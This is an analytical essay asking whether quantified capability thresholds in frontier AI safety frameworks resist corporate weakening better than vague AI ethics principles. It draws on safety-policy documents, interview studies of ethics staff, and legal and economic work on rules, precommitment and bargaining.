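# Are Quantified Capability Thresholds Harder to Dilute than AI Ethics Principles?

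## What is the difference between an ethics principle and a capability threshold?

An AI ethics principle is a general value, such as fairness or accountability, that a company says it will respect when it builds or sells AI. The company gives no test for whether it has kept its word. A capability threshold is a description of a dangerous ability, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. A developer that adopts one promises to have stated safeguards in place once one of its models has that ability. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published commitments of both kinds.

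AI ethics principles came first, and critics soon faulted them for being too vague to constrain anyone. Capability thresholds looked like a remedy because an outsider can, at least in theory, check whether a model has crossed one. How well they work depends on how much discretion a company has to decide what its own commitment requires. The company might set its threshold very high, pick a lenient test, or change the wording when a model gets close.

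### A principle and a commitment side by side

In June 2018 Google published seven principles for its work on AI, which it called "concrete standards". One of them is "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." Google promised to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", particularly in connection with characteristics such as race, gender or income, and conceded that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple". But the text doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be before it counts as unfair, who at Google decides, or what happens to a product that fails. If a speech recogniser made more errors with one regional accent than with another, a critic could call that unfair bias and Google could answer that it was still seeking to avoid it. Both positions would be consistent with the wording.

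Holden Karnofsky described a different kind of promise, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will hold the model back until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those would want to. A model that could advise users as an expert would, answering questions and looking at photographs of a project in progress, would make that expertise available to anyone with access to it.

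The trigger in the example is therefore the ability to give a malicious actor interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

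Karnofsky gives figures for this only in the endnotes, where the malicious actor might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. These figures bring the verbal description close to a quantified threshold, which is a threshold stated as a number on a defined measure. The description still falls short because Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

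The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices for developers of the most capable models, recommends tying each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. This is a usable test of firmness, and Google's bias principle fails it. Two reviewers can agree on every error rate and still disagree about fairness because they hold different values. Given the 10 percent version of Karnofsky's trigger, two reviewers who had watched the same trial would agree. But nobody can run that trial, which would involve making and releasing a weapon, so reviewers have to judge from substitutes and may well disagree about what the substitutes show. The British officials conceded that predefined tests were unlikely to detect every risk reliably enough,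 and that developers might also weigh wider evidence such as expert forecasts. That advice is sensible, but following it again requires judgement.

Ethics principles and capability thresholds differ in degree. Google's 2018 AI principles also included a promise to proceed with materially risky technology only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, read this as a threshold, "albeit a very vague one". Many capability thresholds are vague too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes the definitions in use as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based".

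A number also doesn't guarantee that a threshold measures the right thing. Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds, which count the computing operations used to train a model, and from risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be. The EU's AI Act contains a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds it, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate that harm reliably. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than compute and easier to assess than risk, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

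### From principles to thresholds, 2018 to 2024

Google was one of many organizations with AI principles in 2018. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines, 88 percent of them from after 2016 and 19 of them from private companies. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68. The documents differed on what these principles meant, whom they concerned and how to put them into practice.

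The move to thresholds came on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This was the first safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision procedures. Anthropic based the design on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. Its models at the time appeared to be at AI Safety Level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4.

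METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general proposal a week later. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic credited it with originating the approach. METR hoped that such policies would take developers "from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". In a passage it revised that October after readers complained, it also said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

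OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish similar frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the agreement. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The text ends with a mild version of the British test: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But each company may choose whether its thresholds measure capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or something else.

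METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most such risk management was still voluntary early that year.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is attractive because it fixes "who acts and how, without needing to predict when", as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) puts it. It does this through five parts: a trigger, an evaluation, a person who decides, a required response and a procedure for amendment. A company can keep discretion in any of them.

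The trigger is the capability threshold itself, and its wording determines how much room there is for argument later. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky quoted phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" from the companies' early frameworks and noted that they left "a lot of room for interpretation" about how to test for the capabilities they described. Karnofsky proposed pairing each trigger with the hardest test that a developer could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

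A capability evaluation is any test or study that a developer uses to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a range of them for the expert-adviser example. At the expensive end, novices attempt laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, with and without the model. A developer might instead record human experts coaching novices, then check whether the model can answer the novices' questions as well as the experts did. The cheap option is to give the model a chemistry or biology exam, and most evaluations in 2024 were of this kind. A model that fails the exam is unlikely to be a good adviser, so the developer can make a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold. If the model passes, it remains largely unclear whether it has reached the threshold. A developer that can no longer make a rule-out may apply the safeguards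 as a precaution, without finding that its model has reached the threshold.

Someone has to judge whether test results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that executives typically make the final decision. In the version of Anthropic's framework they assessed, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say. OpenAI's leadership made all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial results, and so has an interest in what the evidence shows.

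The response is the "then" part, usually a mix of restrictions on use and protection of the model's weights. Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying models until the required safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement to the British government, called the company's pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Other responses were looser from the start. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed possible safeguards but left the choice of safeguards for each threshold to case-by-case judgement.

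The main exception to the response is the competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards, or makes them conditional, depending on what rivals do. METR suggested such a clause in its original proposal, with conditions. A developer could continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

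These early documents also all provided for their own replacement, which was reasonable because people knew so little about testing for catastrophic risks. METR wanted changes to be unhurried and transparent. Anthropic required its board to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The Seoul signatories promised to explain their changes publicly. Anthropic has since revised the RSP many times, and since February 2026 the policy has required a periodic Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from the company's models.

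### Seven routes of dilution

Dilution is any change in the wording, measurement, interpretation or application of a commitment that reduces what the company must do. The term is neutral, since a developer may discover that it set a threshold in the wrong place and have good reason to move it. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a correction like this from mere weakening unless the company publishes a log of its changes with reasons.

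A hypothetical commitment using Karnofsky's figures shows where a capability threshold could be diluted. A developer promises to run a trial in which novices, each with six months and $50,000, use its model to attempt a harmless task that stands in for producing a pathogen. If more than 10 percent succeed, the developer will not release the model until an outside team has spent four weeks trying to extract the same advice from it and failed.

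| Route | Invented illustration |
|---|---|
| Choosing a lenient threshold | When drafting the policy, the developer writes 40 percent, a level it does not expect its next few models to reach. |
| Choosing a lenient test | The novices get two afternoons with the model and no help in learning to prompt it. |
| Reading the result generously | Twelve percent succeed, and managers put the excess down to a couple of unusually gifted participants. |
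| Softening the response | The outside team gets four days to attack the safeguards. |
| Invoking an exception | The developer releases the model because a rival already sells a similar one without safeguards. |
| Rewriting the text | A month before the launch, a new version of the policy replaces "10 percent" with "a significant share". |
| Not complying | The developer launches while the trial is still running and tells nobody. |

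Non-compliance is the only route to dilution that has to involve a breach. A well-advised company could take most of the other routes and maintain, sometimes truthfully, that it had followed its policy throughout. The lenient threshold is an awkward case for a different reason. It is lenient from the first version, so there is no stricter text to compare it with.

A company can get around an ethics principle just by interpreting it generously, so Google would never have had to amend its sentence on unfair bias or claim an exception to it. A company that wants more leeway under a precise threshold has to do something more specific, such as changing a figure or shortening a trial, and other people may be able to find out that it did.

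### Two meanings of "harder to dilute"

"Harder to dilute" can mean that the company is less able to weaken a commitment or that it is less able to do so unnoticed, and the two are easy to confuse. If the hypothetical developer's board can change 10 percent to 40 percent with a single vote, publishing the figure does not prevent the vote, but any reader who compares the two versions will see the change. A confidential threshold that only a regulator could alter would be hard for the company to weaken, but the public could not see whether it had changed.

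Arguments for thresholds draw on both meanings. Stelling and colleagues focus on visibility, arguing that when a company states explicitly how much risk it will accept, outsiders have a reference point and can see if the company later loosens its limit. Koessler and colleagues are closer to the other meaning, arguing that a company that settles in advance how much risk is acceptable will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it found is fine. They add that the company also has more reason to produce a low risk estimate.

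Visibility can constrain a company, but only if the change is noticed by someone who can penalize the company for it, such as employees who might leave, customers, a court, or a regulator with the power to fine. The two meanings also require different evidence. Comparing the old and new versions of a framework shows whether a weakening was visible. Evidence that a company was actually unable to weaken its commitment can come only from cases where it had a strong reason to try, with a finished model close to the threshold and a launch date set.

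## Why did AI ethics principles constrain companies so little?

When researchers interviewed employees who had to put AI ethics principles into practice, the employees talked as much about launch dates, revenue targets and lack of authority as about definitions. The principles' weakness is usually blamed on vagueness, which capability thresholds seem to remedy because a company should find it harder to evade a promise that comes with a test. But the other problems the employees described could defeat a precise commitment too.

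### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Medicine also relies on vague principles, but they have had more influence there. Doctors learn to respect their patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and act justly, though these principles don't settle hard cases. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that medical principles depend on four things that AI development lacks: common aims, professional norms, proven methods and accountability.

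Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas companies owe their main fiduciary duty to their shareholders. When a court or an insurer uses an AI system to assess people, those people are usually not the developer's customers, and nobody on the development team has a duty to speak for them. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but strict regulation limits how far they can give in to it.

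Medical norms also have a long history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and later expanded it into detailed opinions on particular practices. Scandals forced some of the largest changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and an American research law of 1974 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared record. They may also never find out whom their design decisions hurt.

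In 2019, AI companies had few tested ways to turn ethics principles into rules for particular situations. Hospitals usually rely on ethics committees, professional boards and past cases to do this, and practitioners revise the rules as they learn. Turning "fairness" into a requirement that an engineer can implement takes several steps, each involving a new value judgement, so people who agree on the principle may still reject the requirement.

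Doctors are accountable for negligence because they can lose their licence to practise and their patients can sue them. Software developers in most countries need no licence, so a developer expelled from a professional association can carry on working as before.

Better definitions would help supply the missing methods but do little about the other problems. A company with a precise definition of unfair bias would still owe its main duty to its shareholders, and the people it treated unfairly might still have no way to penalize it. Mittelstadt's proposals were mostly institutional, including licences for developers of high-risk systems and independent ethical audits. Mittelstadt was also wary of numbers, warning that developers might oversimplify a hard ethical question to make it computable. Mittelstadt argued by analogy, with support from earlier research on professional codes, and did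 not study AI companies from the inside. Researchers who later did found much the same.

### Shared words, different meanings

The missing methods would have had to settle many questions that the guidelines surveyed by Jobin and colleagues left open or answered differently. Transparency was the most common principle, but the documents that included it differed on what organizations should disclose. Some called for source code, and others for a system's limitations, its use of data or the money invested in AI. Audits were mainly proposed by data protection offices and nonprofits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Sixty of the 84 documents mentioned responsibility or accountability, but few defined either term, and they differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should be responsible.

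Some principles also conflicted. For example, larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should take priority in such cases, or who should enforce the principles.

Their survey covered only texts, so it cannot show whether companies took advantage of this latitude. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, had no doubt that they did, and called the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn considered them meaningless because a company can define a word such as "justice" to suit a product it has already decided to build. Even a sincere reader would struggle to apply the Montreal Declaration's call for AI developers to promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures", because information technology helps people communicate and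 do business while its carbon emissions harm other creatures.

Munn calls the principles "isolated" because the companies and university courses around them pay little attention to ethics, so engineers may never notice that a design choice is an ethical one. Munn cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where every participant agreed that ethics mattered but said their development work took no account of it.

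The principles do little to constrain companies because a company faces no consequences for breaking them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review whether its projects complied with its AI principles, but gave the council no power to veto or halt a project. Munn suspects, as Mittelstadt did, that publishing principles helps companies delay legislation.

Munn doubts that anyone can translate fairness into a technical rule without taking sides in a political dispute, yet recommends breaking ethics down into "measurable metrics and discrete goals", backed by audits, lawsuits and fines. These positions are partly compatible, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of fairness to measure how much more often a face-analysis system misclassifies people with darker skin. But a company that decides for itself how large a gap is acceptable keeps much of its discretion.

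Defenders of principles reply that critics expect too much specific guidance from them. "Do no harm" does not settle whether assisted suicide is permissible, but it gives doctors a starting point for writing rules and a shared attitude for situations that no rule covers. People also follow rules more willingly when they accept the values behind them. Defenders argue that some vagueness is unavoidable, because a system cannot satisfy every sensible statistical definition of fairness at once when a trait is more common in one group than in another and predictions are imperfect. In their view, a good guideline would therefore require developers to choose a definition and publish their choice. Defenders add that enforcement is a job for law or certification, so the principles should not be blamed for lacking it.

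This is a fair defence of principles as one part of a larger system. But many companies adopted them when the rest of the system did not exist, and a developer that picks its own definition of fairness can pick a convenient one. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose that, for military AI, an independent ethics board with members from several interested groups should interpret the principles and derive specific criteria from them. This would reduce the developer's discretion even if the criteria were not quantified.

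### Does a written code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, reports an experiment on whether a code of ethics influences the people who write software. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 scenarios, many based on dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

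The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut their emissions only during inspections. Of the 49 professionals with the code, 21 chose to write test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 without it. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers where a code does not. However, students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

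The experiment's groups were small enough that it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured what people said they would do, and the comparison group had read a sentence about ethical standards too. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices where a code was present. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may help reconcile these results. It found that having a code made no discernible difference by itself, and that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture. If that is right, publishing a capability threshold and doing nothing else probably wouldn't change a company's behaviour much either.

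### What the people responsible for ethics reported

Two interview studies examined what happened to ethical concerns inside companies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organizations, mostly conducted in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Both teams found some participants through referrals. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Neither sample can show how common a problem was across the industry, but the accounts in the two studies agree closely.

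Most practitioners in the earlier study said they had no metric that captured the effect of their work. Product teams counted clicks, new users and departing customers, and ethics staff had to describe their results in the same terms to get any credit for them. In the later study, one participant recalled showing engineers a toolkit that compared a model's performance across demographic groups. The engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Outside a few areas such as hiring, ethics staff often had no legal standard to give them.

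These engineers were asking for what a quantified threshold provides, and their question is the best evidence in either study that vagueness did damage. But some of those who spoke to Rakova and colleagues considered inappropriate and misleading metrics a bigger threat than missing ones. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had worked at a company that measured its success by how much people used its platform, a clear metric that discouraged caution. James's team could recommend slowing the platform down only if it proved that the company would otherwise lose more money, and James never saw evidence that strong.

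Both sets of interviews predate the spread of safety frameworks. But *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025), by Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, still recommended a common list of risks drawn from international human rights law. The severity of each risk would depend on how many people it affected, how gravely, and whether the harm could be put right. This is professional opinion drawn from experience, but it suggests that companies did not yet share an agreed set of measures. Allison-Hope and colleagues think detailed requirements suit specific, well-understood problems, such as certifying where a photograph came from, but they expect general procedures to last longer for risks that are still changing.

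Incentives were at least as large a problem as measurement. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness evaluation would need. One former ethics worker described the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious objection would cause delay. In the earlier study, interviewees most often said that their organizations acted on these issues under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some practitioners used that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

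A trust and safety employee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave was once told that it would change everything if the chief executive adopted a "North Star" metric, one of the headline targets that a whole company works towards, for ethics or fairness. Such a metric would have had much more power than the same figure in an ethics team's own report, because the chief executive would have chosen it and people's careers would have depended on it.

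Few ethics staff had any authority of their own. Eleven of the 26 practitioners in the earlier study did ethics work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Ayesha, a doctoral student in the later study who had worked at several companies, wanted leaders to let ethics staff require changes before a launch. In the meantime she relied on good relations with engineers and tried not to message them too often. A director at another large company, whose algorithms academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

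Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled.

Frequent reorganizations further weakened ethics staff who lacked formal power and so depended on personal contacts. James had three different bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier teams had already tried. Speaking up was also risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a bad launch without any protection. Other interviewees said that colleagues from marginalized groups felt such pressure most.

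### Which of these causes would a threshold address?

The interviews don't show how much of the failure came from vagueness. Privacy is a rough comparison, because Munn counts it among the most contested terms in the debate, yet many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees contrasted the informal treatment of AI ethics with the checks that existed for privacy and security. Data protection law is a likely reason, and Mittelstadt mentions it as an exception to the general lack of accountability. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that ambiguity about privacy could even strengthen specialists inside companies, because managers had to rely on the specialists' judgement. Having a privacy check does not prove that it protects anyone, but the comparison suggests that a company may take a vague value seriously when the law supports it and people with some standing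 interpret it.

The table sorts the causes that critics and interviewees reported by what a capability threshold would do about each.

| Reported cause | What a capability threshold would do |
|---|---|
| Nobody has defined the key term | Supplies a definition for one dangerous ability, and leaves fairness and other values undefined |
| Principles conflict and none has priority | Helps if the commitment fixes the response in advance |
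| Ethics staff have to prove harm | Helps if the developer must make a rule-out before release |
| Review comes too late | Helps if the commitment requires evaluation early in development |
| Nobody knows whose job it is | Helps if the safety framework names the person |
| Metrics mislead | No help, and a badly chosen threshold adds another misleading metric |
| Revenue and launch dates come first | No help |
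| Executives can overrule ethics staff | No help while executives also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| Reorganizations scatter knowledge and contacts | Little help, although the written commitment survives |
| Employees who object risk their careers | Little help, although they have a text to quote |
| Breaking the promise carries no penalty | No help without a law, a contract or some other outside pressure |

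Thresholds may improve on principles most by shifting the burden of proof. James's team had to show that harm would follow before the company would give up any growth. By contrast, a developer might promise not to release a model until its own staff have shown that the model is below the threshold. This advantage depends on the wording. If safeguards become compulsory only once someone has demonstrated the dangerous ability, the safety team has the burden of proof again, as James's team did.

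A company can gain several of these benefits without using a number. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. This is close to an if-then commitment with a trigger defined in words. Interviewees who had experienced the process mostly viewed it favorably. It made review earlier and compulsory, which addressed two of the main complaints at other companies.

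Commercial pressure, executive control and the lack of penalties have little to do with how a promise is worded. Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons was much clearer than its promise about unfair bias, but Google still removed the pledge in 2025. Thresholds may even increase the commercial pressure. If a model crosses one, the company may have to delay the release for months while it builds safeguards, after it has already paid to train the model. A team that receives a complaint about fairness can usually promise improvements and launch on time.

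## Why might a threshold be harder to weaken than a principle?

Long before AI safety frameworks existed, lawyers and economists were studying how well promises hold when incentives change. Much of their work suggests that capability thresholds are harder to weaken than ethics principles, but only under conditions that a voluntary framework may not meet. Some of it also suggests that numerical thresholds encourage kinds of evasion that vague principles don't.

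### Deciding before seeing the result

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed have much the same purpose. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard required after they have acted. Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to work out the details for themselves and courts have to do it again. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as a rule requires when they can find out how it applies to their plans without much effort or expense.

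Google's promise to avoid unfair bias is a standard, so nobody has to decide how large a disparity is unfair until a product shows one. By then, Google has a commercial reason to call it fair. A developer that promises extra safeguards if more than 10 percent of novices succeed in a trial sets its limit earlier, when it can't be sure whether its next model will score 4 percent or 40. It has less reason to skew the limit because it doesn't yet know which limit would suit it. This is probably the best theoretical argument for thresholds, though a developer that can forecast its next model's abilities can still set the limit safely above them.

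Early decisions are also easier to agree on. Karnofsky points out in his Carnegie Endowment primer that people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them much later, or never, can accept the same if-then commitment. The doubters expect it to require little more than some testing. But doubters who agreed for that reason may want to renegotiate when the tests start to come back positive.

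A number doesn't by itself make a threshold a rule in Kaplow's sense. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. If a developer sets a threshold at "more than 10 percent of novices" without specifying who counts as a novice or how long they get with the model, it will settle those points after the model exists. A threshold without a number could be more of a rule than that if the developer fixed the test and how to judge it in advance.

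Standards work reasonably well in law partly because a court applies them. The judge knows the facts, usually has no stake in the outcome, and publishes reasons that later courts can follow, so a vague phrase can become fairly predictable over time. Under a voluntary framework, the company applies the standard to itself. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) treats rules mainly as devices for allocating power, and a rule moves power from the people who apply it to the people who wrote it. That could help inside a company if safety staff write the threshold and product managers have to follow it. But Stelling and colleagues' account of the frameworks suggests that the chief executive commonly approves both the threshold and the finding on whether it has been crossed, in which case the rule moves very little power.

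Deciding early also has a drawback. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how specific AI regulation should be, notes that any line is likely to include some systems that pose no significant risk or miss some that do, and that regulators may have to move it as the technology changes. The same holds for a company's thresholds, so a sensible framework needs an amendment procedure, which the company can also use to make changes that suit it. In practice, most frameworks combine fixed tests with broad judgement. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, similarly argues that it is misleading to describe a whole system of corporate law or accounting as based on either rules or principles.

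### Can a company tie its own hands?

A company may be sincere when it publishes a threshold and still want to break its promise later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyses this problem in economic policy. Suppose a government wants oil companies to look for new oil, and so wants them to believe that they can keep their profits. Once they have drilled the wells, a special tax on those profits cannot undo the drilling, so the government is tempted to impose one. The companies foresee this and drill less. The government makes the best decision available at each moment, but ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

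A developer's position is similar. Before training begins, it can promise to pause without giving anything up, and the promise may win the trust of employees and governments. Afterwards the developer has paid for the model, its rivals are about to launch theirs, and every week of delay costs money. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any deviation would be obvious, and procedures that delayed changes to the rules except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only two years after Congress passed them. Two years would be very long in AI, but a developer could similarly promise that no relaxation of its framework will apply to a model it has already started to train.

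Precommitment is stricter still. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Verbeek (2007), the political theorist Jon Elster defines commitment as an act that leaves a person with fewer options later than they would otherwise have had. Publishing a threshold does not meet this definition, because the executives can still launch the model, although they may now lose something by doing so.

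Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains how a penalty can make a promise credible. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to believe that he will refuse. A $2,000 forfeit would not work, because he would spend $19,000 in total, which is still less than the house is worth to him. The penalty has to exceed what the promisor would gain by breaking the promise. For an AI developer, that gain could be months of revenue from a leading model, while the penalty under a voluntary framework is mostly embarrassment.

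Schelling also noticed that the seller could track down the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. Such a bet therefore works best when the person holding it is hard to reach or has no interest in giving way. A developer that can rewrite its own framework in effect holds its own bet and can release itself. Requiring the board's approval, as Anthropic did, brings in other people, but the same commercial arguments may persuade them. Yale, Schelling's university, had a firmer rule for grades. Instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, so students had nothing to gain by pleading with them.

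In an earlier book, Elster treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he later came to doubt that self-binding explains as much as he had thought. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

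Seip's remark applies fairly well to safety frameworks. Safety staff can use a threshold to restrain product managers, and current executives can use one to restrain their successors. A cautious company might hope that its framework becomes a model for laws that bind its competitors, which is one of the main uses Karnofsky sees for voluntary commitments. People who need a threshold to restrain others will defend it against pressure to weaken it, but a threshold that a company adopted only to restrain itself may have no defender.

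Another question is whether the company ought to stay bound. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares its title with Elster's book, describes asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. *Binding the Self* (2023), a philosophy article, argues that a person's earlier decision has authority over a later one only if it better expresses the values the person still holds. Suppose a developer relaxes a threshold because new experiments show that its test overstated the danger. The developer still cares as much about preventing a catastrophe, and the new text serves that aim better. If it relaxes the threshold because a rival has launched first, the earlier text probably expresses its values better. A real amendment may have both motives, and those who propose it will naturally cite the experiments rather than the rival's launch.

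### Making a breach visible

A company might keep its word because it fears being caught breaking it. Schelling cites the journalist Walter Lippmann's comparison with the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break, but not without creating an uproar. Negotiators use their reputations in the same way. Diplomats can credibly refuse to make any concessions if they ensure that their own public will accuse them of appeasement for even a small one.

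Schelling says this works only if the audience knows both the initial position and the final outcome, and that the device fails "if the outcome is inherently not observable". Publishing a capability threshold makes the initial position known. To know the outcome, outsiders also need to know what the model can do, and most of that evidence comes from tests that the developer runs. If the threshold is 10 percent and outsiders have to take the developer's word that 7 percent of novices succeeded, they can't tell whether the developer has crossed it.

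Publishing test results helps only if the developer also commits to a conclusion. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), warned that companies could easily slide from arguing that a model's abilities lie below a certain level to presenting their tests as an exploratory look at those abilities. In the first case, a company might give its model harder and harder tasks until it fails, and an outside expert can check the company's argument. In the second, the expert has nothing definite to refute. Painter also worried that companies would publish detailed evaluations that nobody outside read.

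Schelling also thought that convincing commitments usually had to be "qualitative rather than quantitative", which casts doubt on quantified thresholds. A union that insists on a raise of exactly $2.07½ an hour will struggle to explain why it couldn't accept $2.02¼, because nothing on a continuous scale marks one figure as the place to stop. Round numbers are a little easier to defend. A figure based on a principle such as profit sharing is easier still, because the union can present it as the result of applying that principle.

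A developer that picks 10 percent arbitrarily has the union's problem, because when a model scores 11 it is hard to say why the limit shouldn't be 12. But Schelling was describing people who are still arguing over where to draw a line, and a safety framework has already drawn one. Once the developer has published 10 percent, that figure becomes the default, and anyone who wants 12 has to justify the change. The change will be harder to justify if the developer originally explained why it chose 10. On this argument, the threshold that is hardest to weaken is a number with a published derivation, and a number without one may be little better than a good verbal description.

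Schelling's remarks on what he called casuistry are more favourable to numbers. A negotiator who has decided to give way needs an excuse, ideally a new interpretation of his commitment under which he never gave way. He can find many such excuses in a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" but fewer in a number with a fixed test, which leaves critics a narrower claim to examine.

### When the number becomes the target

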